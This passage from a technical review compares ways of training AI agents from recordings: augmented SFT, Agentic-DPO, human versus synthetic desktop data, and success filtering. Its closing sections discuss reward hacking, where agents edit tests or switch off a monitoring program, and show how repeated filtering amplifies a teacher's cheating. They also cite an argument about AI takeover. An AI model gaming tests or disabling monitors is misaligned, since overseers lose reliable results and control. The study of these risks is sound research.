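If SFT agents ignore errors because their recordings contain none, the obvious remedy is to add some. Lv and colleagues did this with a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They altered 30% of the training data in three ways:

- In some recordings, a tool returned an unexpected reply, such as a notice to use another tool, and the target action responded to it.
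- In others, a necessary tool failed with no alternative, and the target action was a refusal.
- In the rest, the tools had new names and reworded descriptions.

The training objective was still ordinary SFT. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each model lost on three of the hardest tests. Lv and colleagues label the last test "reversed dependencies", but plain SFT's losses match their results for the medical setting, so the RL figure is for that setting.

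| Test | Plain SFT | SFT with altered recordings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading description of the ticket-price tool | 50.4% | 4.1% | 29.6% |
| Error that names a replacement tool | 45.3% | 5.3% | About 2% |
| Medical setting | 28.0% | 9.8% | 3.9% |

Training on altered recordings more than closed the gap with RL on misleading descriptions, and closed about 93% of it on redirections and about 75% in the medical setting. The share of unsolvable problems that the model refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The model kept most of its accuracy on the solvable tests, so it cannot have been refusing everything.

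The repair works best for changes that developers anticipate. Lv and colleagues did not use the test's specific variations to generate the alterations, but both contained the same kinds of change. Using only one kind of alteration mostly fixed the corresponding fault. Adding only unsolvable problems raised refusals to 99.2% but left losses of 32% to 39% on the other tests. Adding only unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss on redirections, but the model still refused only 1.7% of unsolvable problems. Renaming tools helped more widely, also reducing the loss in the third test to 10.6%. The RL model was not trained in altered environments, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT would outperform RL if both trained on the same variety of environments.

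A simpler change is to train the student to predict the environment's replies as well as the agent's actions, by setting the mask in the SFT formula to 1 for the replies too. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a student that can predict a reply has learned something about the consequences of its actions. The change made little difference after SFT alone. After GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict replies scored 4.2 points higher than one that had not, on a code-editing benchmark that neither stage had trained on. Recordings can evidently contain useful information that standard SFT discards, but in this case the student needed RL to benefit from it.

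### Training against the student's likely mistakes

SFT shows the student what the teacher did, but not which of the student's own tendencies to avoid. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, add that information without running the environment. They first train the student by ordinary SFT. At a recorded step, they then have the student propose four actions and discard any that match the teacher's. Of the rest, they take the one to which the student gives the highest probability and treat it as a mistake. The student then trains to prefer the teacher's action, using a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The loss for one pair is

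$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p^+}{p^-} - \log\frac{p^+_{\text{ref}}}{p^-_{\text{ref}}}\right]\right)$$

Here p⁺ is the student's probability for the teacher's action and p⁻ its probability for the mistake. The subscript "ref" marks the same probabilities in a copy of the student frozen after SFT. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant that Chen and Yuille reduce for longer actions. Suppose the frozen copy assigned a probability of 30% to the teacher's action and 60% to the mistake, and the student now assigns them 60% and 20%. The bracket has risen from 0 to log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8, so the loss has fallen. Training also keeps the ordinary SFT loss, at half weight, so that the student does not lower the probability of both actions.

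Chen and Yuille also vary the recordings, much as Lv and colleagues did. They rename tools, write the same call in different formats, and insert earlier mistakes with their corrections. The table separates the effect of this variety from that of the preference training, using success rates on τ-bench retail, where the agent serves a simulated customer over many turns.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
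|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| SFT with varied recordings | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| GRPO | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

Training on varied recordings closed between 11% and 41% of the gap between SFT and GRPO, and Agentic-DPO closed all of it. For the two smaller models, Agentic-DPO beat GRPO by about three points, which is more than the variation between training runs. At 9B the lead was 1.4 points, less than that variation, so the result is best treated as a tie. Each training step of the 9B model took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with SFT, and 13.6 times as long with GRPO.

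This is strong evidence that a student can get much of RL's benefit from recordings, but it does not test transfer to a new kind of task. Chen and Yuille tested that by altering the tools in StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, in seven ways that their training had not included. The 2B model scored 52.3% after SFT, 61.2% after SFT with varied recordings and 86.9% after Agentic-DPO. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the preference training, because in their main results, which cover nine kinds of change, SFT with varied recordings scored 81.1% and Agentic-DPO 85.5%. They do not explain why the two sets of results differ. GRPO scored 79.8% in the main results, so SFT with varied recordings may have been enough to match it.

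The gains were smaller on a different benchmark. Chen and Yuille trained the 9B model on ToolACE and tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard without further training. On the Live part, the model scored 56.1% before training, 51.5% after SFT and 57.2% after Agentic-DPO. On the other part, the scores were 82.7%, 81.9% and 84.2%. Agentic-DPO avoided the decline caused by SFT, but improved on the original model by only 1.1 and 1.5 points. Chen and Yuille did not run GRPO in this test, so the remaining gap with RL can't be estimated from it.

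Agentic-DPO can correct mistakes only in situations that the teacher reached. If a student repairing software opens the wrong copy of a file, the method can teach it to prefer the right copy, but it can't teach it how to recover twenty turns later. The method also treats any action that differs from the teacher's as a mistake. That may be reasonable when a customer's request has one correct next step. In software repair, however, the student might propose a different but equally good fix. The preference loss would train it to avoid that fix, whereas both fixes would earn a reward for passing the tests.

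## Whether recordings of people can supply the skill

Training on recordings of people avoids the use of teachers trained by RL. If a student learned long tasks from such recordings alone, that would be strong evidence that the skill does not depend on RL. The main experiments use ordinary desktop and web tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or finding a product in an online store.

### What the recordings leave out

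*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentNet, the main public collection of recordings of people working at a desktop. It has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Annotators installed a program that ran in the background and recorded their screen, their mouse and keyboard input, and a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen.

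A raw recording can contain thousands of small mouse movements and key presses. Wang and colleagues merged these into actions such as clicking at a position or typing a phrase, and paired each action with a screenshot. For a click, they used a screenshot from before the mouse started moving, because a later one would show the pointer already over the correct button and the student could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

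The recordings do not include what the person was thinking. If someone opens a menu, closes it and opens another, the recording doesn't show whether they were looking for a setting or clicked the wrong thing. A model trained only on the actions and screenshots from about 27,000 recordings scored just 4.4% on OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add the missing reasoning. For each step, Claude compared the screenshots before and after the action and judged whether the action was correct. It then wrote thoughts that could have led to the action, including a plan and comments on earlier mistakes. With this reasoning and other changes to the training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about the same number of recordings scored 18.5%.

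Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues allowed mistakes. In training, they skipped the actions that Claude had marked as wrong but kept the corrections that followed, much like Tao and colleagues' error masking. Attempts that fail outright are rarer in the recordings, since projects usually ask annotators to finish the task.

The better agents trained on AgentNet are not clear examples of reward-free imitation, because Claude wrote the reasoning in their training data. The agent trained without that reasoning is closer to reward-free imitation, and it failed at almost everything. This failure doesn't show that people's skill can't be copied, since the agent never saw the thinking behind their actions. People could explain their steps aloud as they work, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

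### AgentNet against recordings of a model

Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, report the sharpest contrast between human and synthetic recordings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already trained to operate computers, solved 26.3% of OSWorld tasks before they trained it further. One pass over the human recordings in AgentNet cut its score to between 8% and 10%, while one pass over 93,000 synthetic recordings raised it to 45.0%.

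Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 produced all the synthetic recordings. It generated the tasks and carried them out, and for part of the dataset it first checked that each task was possible on the current desktop. Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's poor result on annotators' mistakes and a narrow range of tasks, few of which involve several applications. But the two datasets also differ in ways that have little to do with whether a person or a model made the recordings.

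One difference is that the synthetic dataset is larger, with 3.1 million training examples, one for each step, while AgentNet has about 420,000 steps. One pass through the data therefore updated the model about 4,800 times with the synthetic dataset and 750 times with AgentNet. In a separate test that stopped at about 700 updates, four selections of synthetic recordings produced scores between 24.9% and 30.9%, close to where the model had started. Most of the 18.7-point gain therefore depended on longer training with more data. However, the amount of data does not explain the damage from AgentNet, because even the worst of these four models scored about 15 points higher than the best AgentNet result.

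The format of the recordings may explain part of the damage. Early in training on the synthetic data, the model scored only 11.7%, hardly better than with AgentNet. Switching a trained agent to an unfamiliar way of writing its thoughts and actions apparently hurts it at first, whoever made the recordings. Only the model trained on Kimi-K2.5's recordings recovered. Each synthetic example showed up to three recent screenshots and a text summary of older steps, the same format the model would see in the test. Jung and colleagues describe no such matching for AgentNet. If its examples had a different layout, the model was trained on one kind of input and tested on another.

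The synthetic tasks also resemble the test, OSWorld, more closely than AgentNet's tasks do. OSWorld mainly runs on Ubuntu, while about 18,000 of AgentNet's recordings come from Windows and macOS. Kimi-K2.5 worked on desktops that Jung and colleagues had set up partly from OSWorld's configuration files. Nearly half of its labeled recordings use LibreOffice, which OSWorld also uses heavily. People still contributed to the synthetic data, since Kimi-K2.5 was given AgentNet's task descriptions as examples of style.

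Human demonstrators also click more often, with clicks making up about 63% of actions in AgentNet and 41% in the synthetic recordings, which rely more on the keyboard. People can easily hit a small button, but models often miss. In *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people checked 576 actions that a 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent proposed in professional software. The agent chose the right action 85.9% of the time, but when the action needed a position on the screen, it found the right target only 52.4% of the time. A model trained to copy people's preference for the mouse may therefore come to depend on one of its weakest skills.

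### What longer training gets from the same people

Wang and colleagues had much more success with AgentNet. Their 7-billion-parameter agent, OpenCUA-7B, scored 28.1%, although the model they started from had little skill at operating a desktop. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model on human recordings from AgentNet and a second collection, but it scored 9.3%. The table orders these runs by amount of training, and the amount shown for Jung and colleagues is the maximum their settings allow.

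| Run | Starting model | Training tokens | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, human recordings only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 billion | 9.3% |
| Jung and colleagues, AgentNet | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Up to 12.6 billion | 8% to 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, shorter training | Qwen2-VL-7B | 30 billion | 20.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, longer training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200 billion | 28.1% |

Judging by the scores, short training seems to explain much of AgentNet's poor results elsewhere, as it did for SFT in Ren and colleagues' reasoning experiments. But Wang and colleagues also changed the training data. About 60% of the tokens in their longest run were general text and images, and another 20% were for training the model to find things on a screen. They also had about 41,000 recordings, including many from Moonshot AI that are not public.

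Larger students did better. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 34.8% with a limit of 100 steps, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 45.0%, up from 3.9% and 5.0% for the original models. Besides Claude's reasoning, the training data behind the 45.0% included 8,000 recordings of a system built around OpenAI's o3, so the result doesn't come from human recordings alone. The 72-billion-parameter model was also ten times as large as Jung and colleagues' student, whose score it matched. Human recordings can teach a model to operate a desktop, but on current evidence recordings of a strong agent do it more efficiently.

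### Matching the tasks

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences. They used only the AgentNet recordings that matched the operating system and applications in the test, and allowed each method 1,000 training recordings. For comparison, they had GPT-5.1 write tasks and Claude carry them out. They also tested their own method, in which a model starts from a checked demonstration and branches off to do related tasks.

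| Starting model | Before training | AgentNet | Ordinary synthetic | Branching synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.9% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 16.4% | 17.8% | 20.6% |

The test had 214 OSWorld tasks, so AgentNet trailed the ordinary synthetic recordings by at most three tasks. The large difference that Jung and colleagues found nearly disappears here. Training on AgentNet helped the two weak models, while the stronger one completed one fewer task. The branching method did better, but it started from OSWorld's desktops, though not from the test tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on only 300 of the branching recordings, its score fell to 13.1%, then rose with more data. This again suggests that a little training in a new format can hurt a capable agent, even when a model made the recordings.

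The best-matched comparison of human and agent recordings uses web tasks. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to people and to an agent based on Google's Gemini. They collected 2,700 recordings from each, trained a student model on each set, and tested both models on three benchmarks that use live websites.

| Demonstrators | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
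|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini agent | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

This is better evidence that people's recordings are harder to learn from, because neither the choice of tasks nor the number of recordings can explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because people took detours as they explored unfamiliar websites, while the Gemini agent read a text description of each page and could go more directly to the right link. In the full collection, human recordings averaged 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for the Gemini agent working alone. People also scrolled by varying amounts, while the agent always scrolled by one screen, so its actions were easier to predict.

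The human recordings also lacked reasoning, so a model had to write thoughts for them afterwards, whereas the Gemini agent's thoughts came from the same model that chose its actions. Gupta and colleagues list the style and quality of the added thoughts among the possible reasons that the human data helped so little. Adding 28,000 human recordings to 106,000 synthetic ones raised the WebVoyager score from 67.8% to 68.5% and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score from 22.0% to 21.4%.

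The detours in human recordings might be more useful for long tasks, where an agent has to explore and recover from mistakes, but these benchmarks mostly favor a short route to the answer. The experiment with 28,000 human recordings limited student models to 30 steps, which would put a model that had learned to explore like a person at a disadvantage.

Human recordings can be easier to copy than synthetic ones. In robot control, *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports that SFT on human demonstrations produced a 97.7% success rate, while SFT on the same number of successful synthetic demonstrations produced 56.7%. The synthetic movements were faster than a person's, but slowing them to human speeds closed only 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap on one set of tasks. Before training, the model also predicted the slowed synthetic movements slightly better than the human ones, so unfamiliarity does not explain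 the gap either. The quality of the demonstrator probably matters more than whether it is a person.

### The supply of human recordings

Recording people doing short tasks is cheap. AgentNet took six months and 634 part-time annotators, who each completed about ten tasks an hour. Wang and colleagues paid them about $20,000 in total, roughly $9 an hour. Generating reasoning with Claude cost another $0.60 per task, bringing the total to about $32,000, or $1.40 per recording. Wei and colleagues' synthetic recordings cost $0.47 each, about a third as much.

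Long tasks that need expertise would cost much more. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, recording a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, which takes 1.6 hours, would cost $160, and a collection of such recordings the size of AgentNet would cost about $3.6 million. Few universities could afford this, but a frontier laboratory could, so Millidge's suggestion that laboratories could pay experts for demonstrations is realistic. AgentNet's annotators were often not experts, and Wang and colleagues say the annotators may not have known the most effective way to do a task, such as using a shortcut or writing a script.

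Nayak and colleagues recorded experts doing roughly 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications, for a total of about 55 hours of continuous video. The tasks average about 20 seconds each, so the recordings show how to use specialized software but little about how to manage a long project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an average of 497 words of description and reasoning to each step. Nayak and colleagues used the recordings to test existing agents but did not train one on the videos, so it is unclear how much such training would help.

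Lu and colleagues avoided paying annotators for most of their data by using YouTube tutorials. A tutorial shows the pointer and the typed text but has no log of the person's actions, so they trained two models to reconstruct one. The first detects when an action happened, and the second identifies what it was, such as where the person clicked. The models extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos. GPT-5 then wrote a thought for each step, using the screen and what the narrator said around that time. These thoughts are closer to people's own reasoning than those in AgentNet, although a model still chose the words.

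The reconstructed logs contain many errors. On new tutorials, the first model found about 70% of the actions, and reviewers accepted about 66% of the second model's answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, fewer than half of the actions in a typical video were logged correctly. Training on the logs still helped. The starting model solved 4.5% of OSWorld tasks, and SFT on ordinary human recordings raised this to 9.3%. With training on the videos before SFT, the model solved 14.1% with a limit of 20 steps and 15.8% with a limit of 50.

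The model without video training gained nothing from the extra steps. Lu and colleagues attribute the video-trained model's gain to the length of the tutorials, which average 39 steps and show people persisting through longer tasks. But the videos also added 26 billion tokens of training, and they did not compare this with more training on ordinary recordings. OpenCUA-7B reached 28.1% from the same starting model without the videos.

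Employers could collect far longer recordings by logging their staff at work. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Meta program, announced in April 2026, that logs employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. Meta argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. A similar program covering 1,000 people for six hours a day would produce 6,000 hours of recordings daily, almost as much as the 7,377 hours of usable video that Lu and colleagues found on YouTube. Most of these recordings would lack a stated task, a clear end and any explanation, so a model would probably have to add those as well.

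More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the logging. Meta first let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later in June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the program. By September, Meta had suspended it after protests and a leak that exposed the collected data inside the company, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). Real work includes private messages and passwords, so consent and security may limit the supply of recordings more than money does. AgentNet's annotators could review everything before submitting it, which protects privacy but also makes the recordings less like real work.

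### Imitating people in games

Games offer an older and cleaner test, because developers can record millions of human games and measure skill precisely. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, first learned the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating 971,000 recorded games, with extra training on games that very strong players won. This version ranked above 84% of human players. After RL, in which it played against versions of itself, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%. Imitation had produced a good player before RL, even though the game requires thousands of actions and StarCraft players do not write down their reasoning. The result was not entirely reward-free, because DeepMind selected the games for the extra training partly by who won.

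In 2022, Baker and colleagues described OpenAI's Minecraft agent, which used the approach that Lu and colleagues later adapted for tutorials. A model inferred the players' actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, and the agent learned to imitate them. It could chop down trees and make a crafting table, and further imitation taught it to make stone tools. The agent was then trained with RL, which rewarded it for each item needed to make a diamond pickaxe. After that, it could make the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, a task that takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. An agent trained with RL but without imitation earned almost no reward.

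RL may also improve desktop agents trained on recordings of people. With a limit of 50 steps, one of Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agents solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt but 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. Wang and colleagues trained their agents by SFT alone, so they did not test whether RL would make those successes more common.

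## Whether choosing successful recordings brings the outcome reward back

DeepMind selected some of the StarCraft recordings used to train AlphaStar by who won the game. Developers of software agents often use a stricter filter called rejection sampling, in which the student trains only on attempts that passed the tests. Selecting recordings by outcome may therefore bring back the outcome reward that a developer chose imitation to avoid.

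### What a filter does to the student

Let π(τ) be the probability that the teacher makes attempt τ. Let r(τ) be 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the share of attempts that pass. Among the attempts a developer keeps, the probabilities are

$$\pi(\tau \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)}{p}$$

SFT on these recordings trains the student to act as the teacher does when it succeeds.

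Suppose a teacher repairs bugs in two ways. Method A changes the line where the error appears, and method B first traces the error to its source. The teacher uses A in 80% of attempts and succeeds in 25% of those. It uses B in the other 20% and succeeds in 75% of those. Suppose also that nothing in a task shows in advance which method will work. Of 100 attempts, 20 succeed with A and 15 with B. A student that copies those 35 successes perfectly will use A 57% of the time and B 43%, and it will succeed more often than its teacher.

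The developer can then have the student make its own attempts, filter those, and train on them again:

| Agent | Uses A | Uses B | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Student after one round | 57% | 43% | 46% |
| Student after two rounds | 31% | 69% | 60% |
| Student after three rounds | 13% | 87% | 69% |

Each round triples the ratio of B to A, because B succeeds three times as often. With enough rounds the student would use B almost every time and succeed in nearly 75% of attempts. It could not exceed 75%, because no attempt uses a third method.

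From the second round on, this is a simple form of RL. The quantity that outcome-rewarded RL maximizes is the expected reward J, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

SFT on an attempt would move the student in the direction ∇ log π. Multiplying by r leaves out the failures, so the first SFT update on the student's own filtered attempts points, on average, in the same direction as an update that raises its success rate. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

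The main practical difference is the number of rounds. Peng and colleagues ran RL for up to 150 updates, with the student making new attempts along the way. A developer who filters a teacher's recordings usually does it once. The formula shows that one round of filtering makes any given attempt at most 1/p times as likely. In the public collection that *SWE-Prime* draws on, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved its task in 32,161 of 67,074 attempts, or 48%, so filtering that collection can at most roughly double the share of any behavior.

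Repeating the filter also works less reliably in practice than in the table. Lauffer and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student got much worse when it trained on its own successful attempts, perhaps because those attempts still contained its bad habits.

Filtering for success also changes the mix of tasks. If a teacher solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and attempts equal numbers of each, nine tenths of the recordings that pass will come from easy tasks. The student then sees few examples of the hard tasks, which it most needs to learn.

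### Training without a success check

Shen and colleagues directly compared different degrees of checking. In their method, the teacher changes some code and then tries to reproduce the change from a description. The check is the overlap, which is the share of the first patch that reappears in the second. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote the first patch from a vague prompt stating that a randomly chosen function had a certain type of bug.

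Shen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on second attempts with a minimum overlap of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. With up to 7,400 recordings, the stricter checks brought no benefit, and all the scores were within 2.9 points of one another. Students trained on first attempts did about as well, which is more surprising because a first attempt has no correct answer to compare with, and the bug in the prompt may not have existed. They dropped the overlap requirement for their main model, SERA-32B.

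They could still have missed a small effect, with only three runs for each threshold. Their statistical test of the four thresholds gave p = 0.066, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But they judged the unchecked second attempts to be as good as the checked ones or better, so any difference did not favor the stricter checks.

Overlap is also an imperfect substitute for correctness. Shen and colleagues found that it closely follows test results across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, but they compared the average scores of whole evaluations, which does not establish that overlap identifies which individual attempts are correct. In the training data, overlap was measured against the teacher's own first patch, which could be wrong. A filter based on real tests might have helped more.

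Other properties of the recordings mattered much more than the check. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and left only its commands, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%. They also trained students on recordings that exceeded the student's 32,000-token limit and had been cut to fit. Students scored 43.0% when the recordings had lost only a little at the end, and 37.5% when the researchers picked long recordings at random.

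Ludwig and colleagues trained a stronger agent without selecting by success. In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, the teacher could search and edit files but was told not to run any Python code. Neither the teacher nor the researchers found out whether a fix worked. Ludwig and colleagues discarded the roughly 35% of attempts that broke this rule, as well as attempts that ran out of steps, changed nothing or made repeated tool errors. This left 300,000 recordings of 150,000 tasks for training.

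Giving up on tests made many more tasks available, because only about 13,500 of the 180,000 tasks the researchers had gathered came with an environment in which the project would run. The second stage, SWE-HERO, used those 13,500. The teacher could now run code, and the researchers kept about 13,000 of its attempts, whether or not the attempts had solved the task.

| Recordings used to train the 32B student | SWE-bench Verified |
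|---|---|
| SWE-HERO only | 55.7% |
| SWE-ZERO only | 57.5% |
| SWE-ZERO, then SWE-HERO | 62.2% |

The second stage added 4.7 points, so it helps a student to see a teacher run code and respond to the results. Training on these recordings differs from outcome reward because the results appear as text, as they would in a recording of any programmer at work, and the researchers did not use them to choose between attempts.

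Song and colleagues started from the same base model, selected their recordings with tests and then added RL. Their agent scored 61.4%, slightly less than the 62.2% that Ludwig and colleagues reached without a filter. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of a filter, because Ludwig and colleagues had roughly 25 times as many recordings and the two groups used different teachers. Ludwig and colleagues did not train a student on successful attempts alone, which would have measured the filter's effect.

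One of their rules did use part of the known answer. To remove shortcuts, they discarded any attempt that edited a file the developers had changed when updating the tests. A failed attempt that took no such shortcut could still pass the rule.

Failed attempts may do little harm because a strong teacher does much of the work correctly even when the final patch is wrong. It finds the relevant files, reads them in a sensible order and uses its tools properly. Shen and colleagues explain their result this way, and Hou and colleagues found something similar with wrong solutions in mathematics. An unfiltered collection from a strong teacher also contains many successes. If Ludwig and colleagues' teacher did as well on their tasks as it did in the collection behind *SWE-Prime*, about half of the SWE-HERO recordings were successes.

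### Using the good parts of failed attempts

Peng and colleagues tried to find the useful steps in failed attempts. Their dataset has 107,185 recordings, of which 32,536 are of failed attempts. For each failure, they showed the teacher the whole attempt and the test result, and asked it to estimate how likely the agent had been, at various points, to succeed. The student then trained only on steps where the estimate rose by at least five percentage points.

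Suppose the estimate starts at 30%. It rises to 50% when the agent opens the right file and to 60% when it reproduces the bug, then drops to 40% after a bad edit and 5% at submission. The student learns to open the file and reproduce the bug, and it uses the other steps only as context. In 98.9% of the failed attempts, the estimate rose at first and then fell. The useful stretches were typically about two steps long.

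A student trained on 32,000 successful recordings scored 59.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the useful steps from about 32,000 failures raised the score to 61.2%. But the second student had twice as many recordings, and Peng and colleagues did not report a score for a student trained on 64,000 successes. Their full dataset has about 42,000 more successes than this experiment used, and the student trained on it scored another 3.1 points higher. More successes might therefore have helped as much as the failures did.

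This method still depends on outcomes. When the teacher judged the steps of each failed attempt, it had access to the fact that the attempt had failed, and the successful recordings had all passed the tests. The experiment shows that discarding every failure wastes useful material, but it does not show how a student would perform if nobody had checked the results.

### Good and bad recordings among the successes

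An attempt can pass the tests and still be a poor example. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examined successful attempts by two teachers on SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python issues. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, 7.6% of the successful attempts had used all 100 turns without finishing properly, but their patches happened to pass. A larger problem was that the teacher never succeeded on 70.2% of the tasks, so the filter left the student with no recordings of them.

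The researchers used the developers' own fix, the reference patch, to build better recordings. They first had language models list the facts an agent must discover, such as which function returns the wrong value, and the milestones it must reach before it could write that fix. A typical task had 18 of these. The teacher then attempted the task without seeing the fix, and the system compared several possible ten-step continuations. It could rewrite one step in a continuation to steer the teacher toward the next fact or milestone. It chose the shortest continuation that made enough progress, kept the first half and repeated the process.

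The table shows how students based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored on SWE-bench Verified after training on recordings from each teacher.

| Recordings | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 39.6% | 38.4% |
| The same, with error masking | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Curated recordings, same number | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| All 1,800 curated recordings | 50.4% | 49.0% |

The main reported gain is 10.8 points, but when the number of recordings was held equal, curation added only 2.8 points for one teacher and 0.8 for the other. Most of the improvement came from having more recordings, including many of tasks that the teacher had failed to solve alone. Giving the teacher four times as many additional ordinary attempts did not close the gap. The researchers do not report testing the simpler alternative of keeping the teacher's failed attempts, as Ludwig and colleagues did,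 so some of the gain might have been possible without curation.

Hints from the answer can also make a recording worse for training. The researchers rejected any rewritten step that mentioned a file or made a claim the agent had no grounds for yet. Without this check, the student scored 43.2% instead of 50.4%, presumably because it had learned to jump to conclusions, which works only for someone who already knows the answer.

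*SWE-Prime* selects from existing recordings instead of building new ones. It starts with the 32,161 successes and averages five scores for each:

- whether the agent read the code before its first edit and ran a check after its last one
- how rarely its tool calls failed, compared with other recordings
- whether it avoided making the same call twice in a row
- whether it avoided looking up the real fix in the project's history
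- whether its patch was no larger than the reference patch

The pylint recording described earlier would get zero on the third score because it repeated a search command, even though the repair succeeded. On the last score, if the developers had changed one file and ten lines, a patch that changes two files and 40 lines would get 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.125.

The method groups similar issues and takes the best recordings from each group until it has a tenth of the total. A language model then grades each stretch of work within those recordings, and the student trains only on the stretches with high grades. This beat training on all 32,161 successes for all three base models on both benchmarks. The largest relative gain on SWE-bench Pro was 12.2%, about half the largest on SWE-bench Verified. Training on a random tenth of the successes did substantially worse, so the improvement came from the selection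 and not from using less data.

Both methods still rely on known correct answers. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses the reference patch to guide each recording, then discards any whose final patch fails the tests. *SWE-Prime* considers only attempts that passed and uses the reference patch to judge the size of a repair, detect cheating and grade the stretches of work. Their results show that a recording's value depends on much more than passing a test, but they do not show that developers can judge that value without knowing the answer.

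A program can compute three of *SWE-Prime*'s five scores from the recording alone, by checking whether the agent read before editing, had failed calls or repeated itself. Nobody has reported applying just those three scores to unfiltered attempts. The nearest example is OpenThoughts-Agent, which selected recordings by length without checking for success.

### Whether one round of filtering counts

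When a student learns from a strong teacher, dropping the success check probably lowers its score on SWE-bench Verified by zero to three points. This estimate rests mainly on Shen and colleagues' experiment, and Ludwig and colleagues' high score supports it. It may not hold for better students. Shen and colleagues suggest that checking or RL could become necessary once a student has learned all it can from unchecked recordings.

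Leaving out the filter should also do more harm when the teacher is weak. If only 5% of the teacher's attempts succeed, an unfiltered collection is almost entirely failures, and filtering can make a good method up to 20 times as common. The filter matters most when the student is its own teacher. A student trained on all of its own attempts would, on average, not change, because it would be copying what it already does.

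A developer who wants no outcome reward in training should count even one round of filtering as outcome reward. Filtering raises the probability of whatever passes the tests, for the same reason that RL does, and it doesn't meet the definition of reward-free imitation used here. One round on a teacher's recordings adds a small amount of outcome reward, but repeated rounds on the student's own attempts are effectively RL. Suppose a teacher cheats in 1% of its attempts, always passes when it cheats, and passes half the time otherwise. One round of filtering raises the share of cheating to about 2%. If the developer then keeps filtering the student's own attempts and its honest work gets no better, cheating reaches 24% after five rounds in total and 91% after ten.

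Dropping the filter seems to do little harm when the teacher is strong, so a developer with this concern has good reason to drop it. Outcomes would still have some influence, because developers also choose their data and settings by benchmark score. Shen and colleagues, for example, compared their options on SWE-bench Verified. But they were choosing among dozens of trained models, which allows much less selection than choosing among tens of thousands of attempts.

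The larger source of outcome reward is the teacher's own RL, which shaped its failed attempts as much as its successes.

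## Whether imitation avoids the risks attributed to outcome reward

Outcome-rewarded RL makes a software agent more likely to edit the tests, or to write code that handles only the tested inputs, if doing so lets it pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. They also worry that agents on long tasks may take harmful shortcuts that nobody foresaw, such as switching off a monitoring program because it slows the work.

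SFT creates no such pressure, because it reinforces a trick only if the demonstrator used it. Supporters of imitation therefore hope that agents trained this way will be less likely to exploit flawed tests or pursue their goals by unexpected means. But a student can still pick up bad behavior from its demonstrator or from earlier training.

### The case for copying people

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a very advanced model trained only to imitate people. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes toward good imitations. They do not extend this argument to reinforcement learners, which might understand perfectly well what people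 want but choose their actions to maximize reward.

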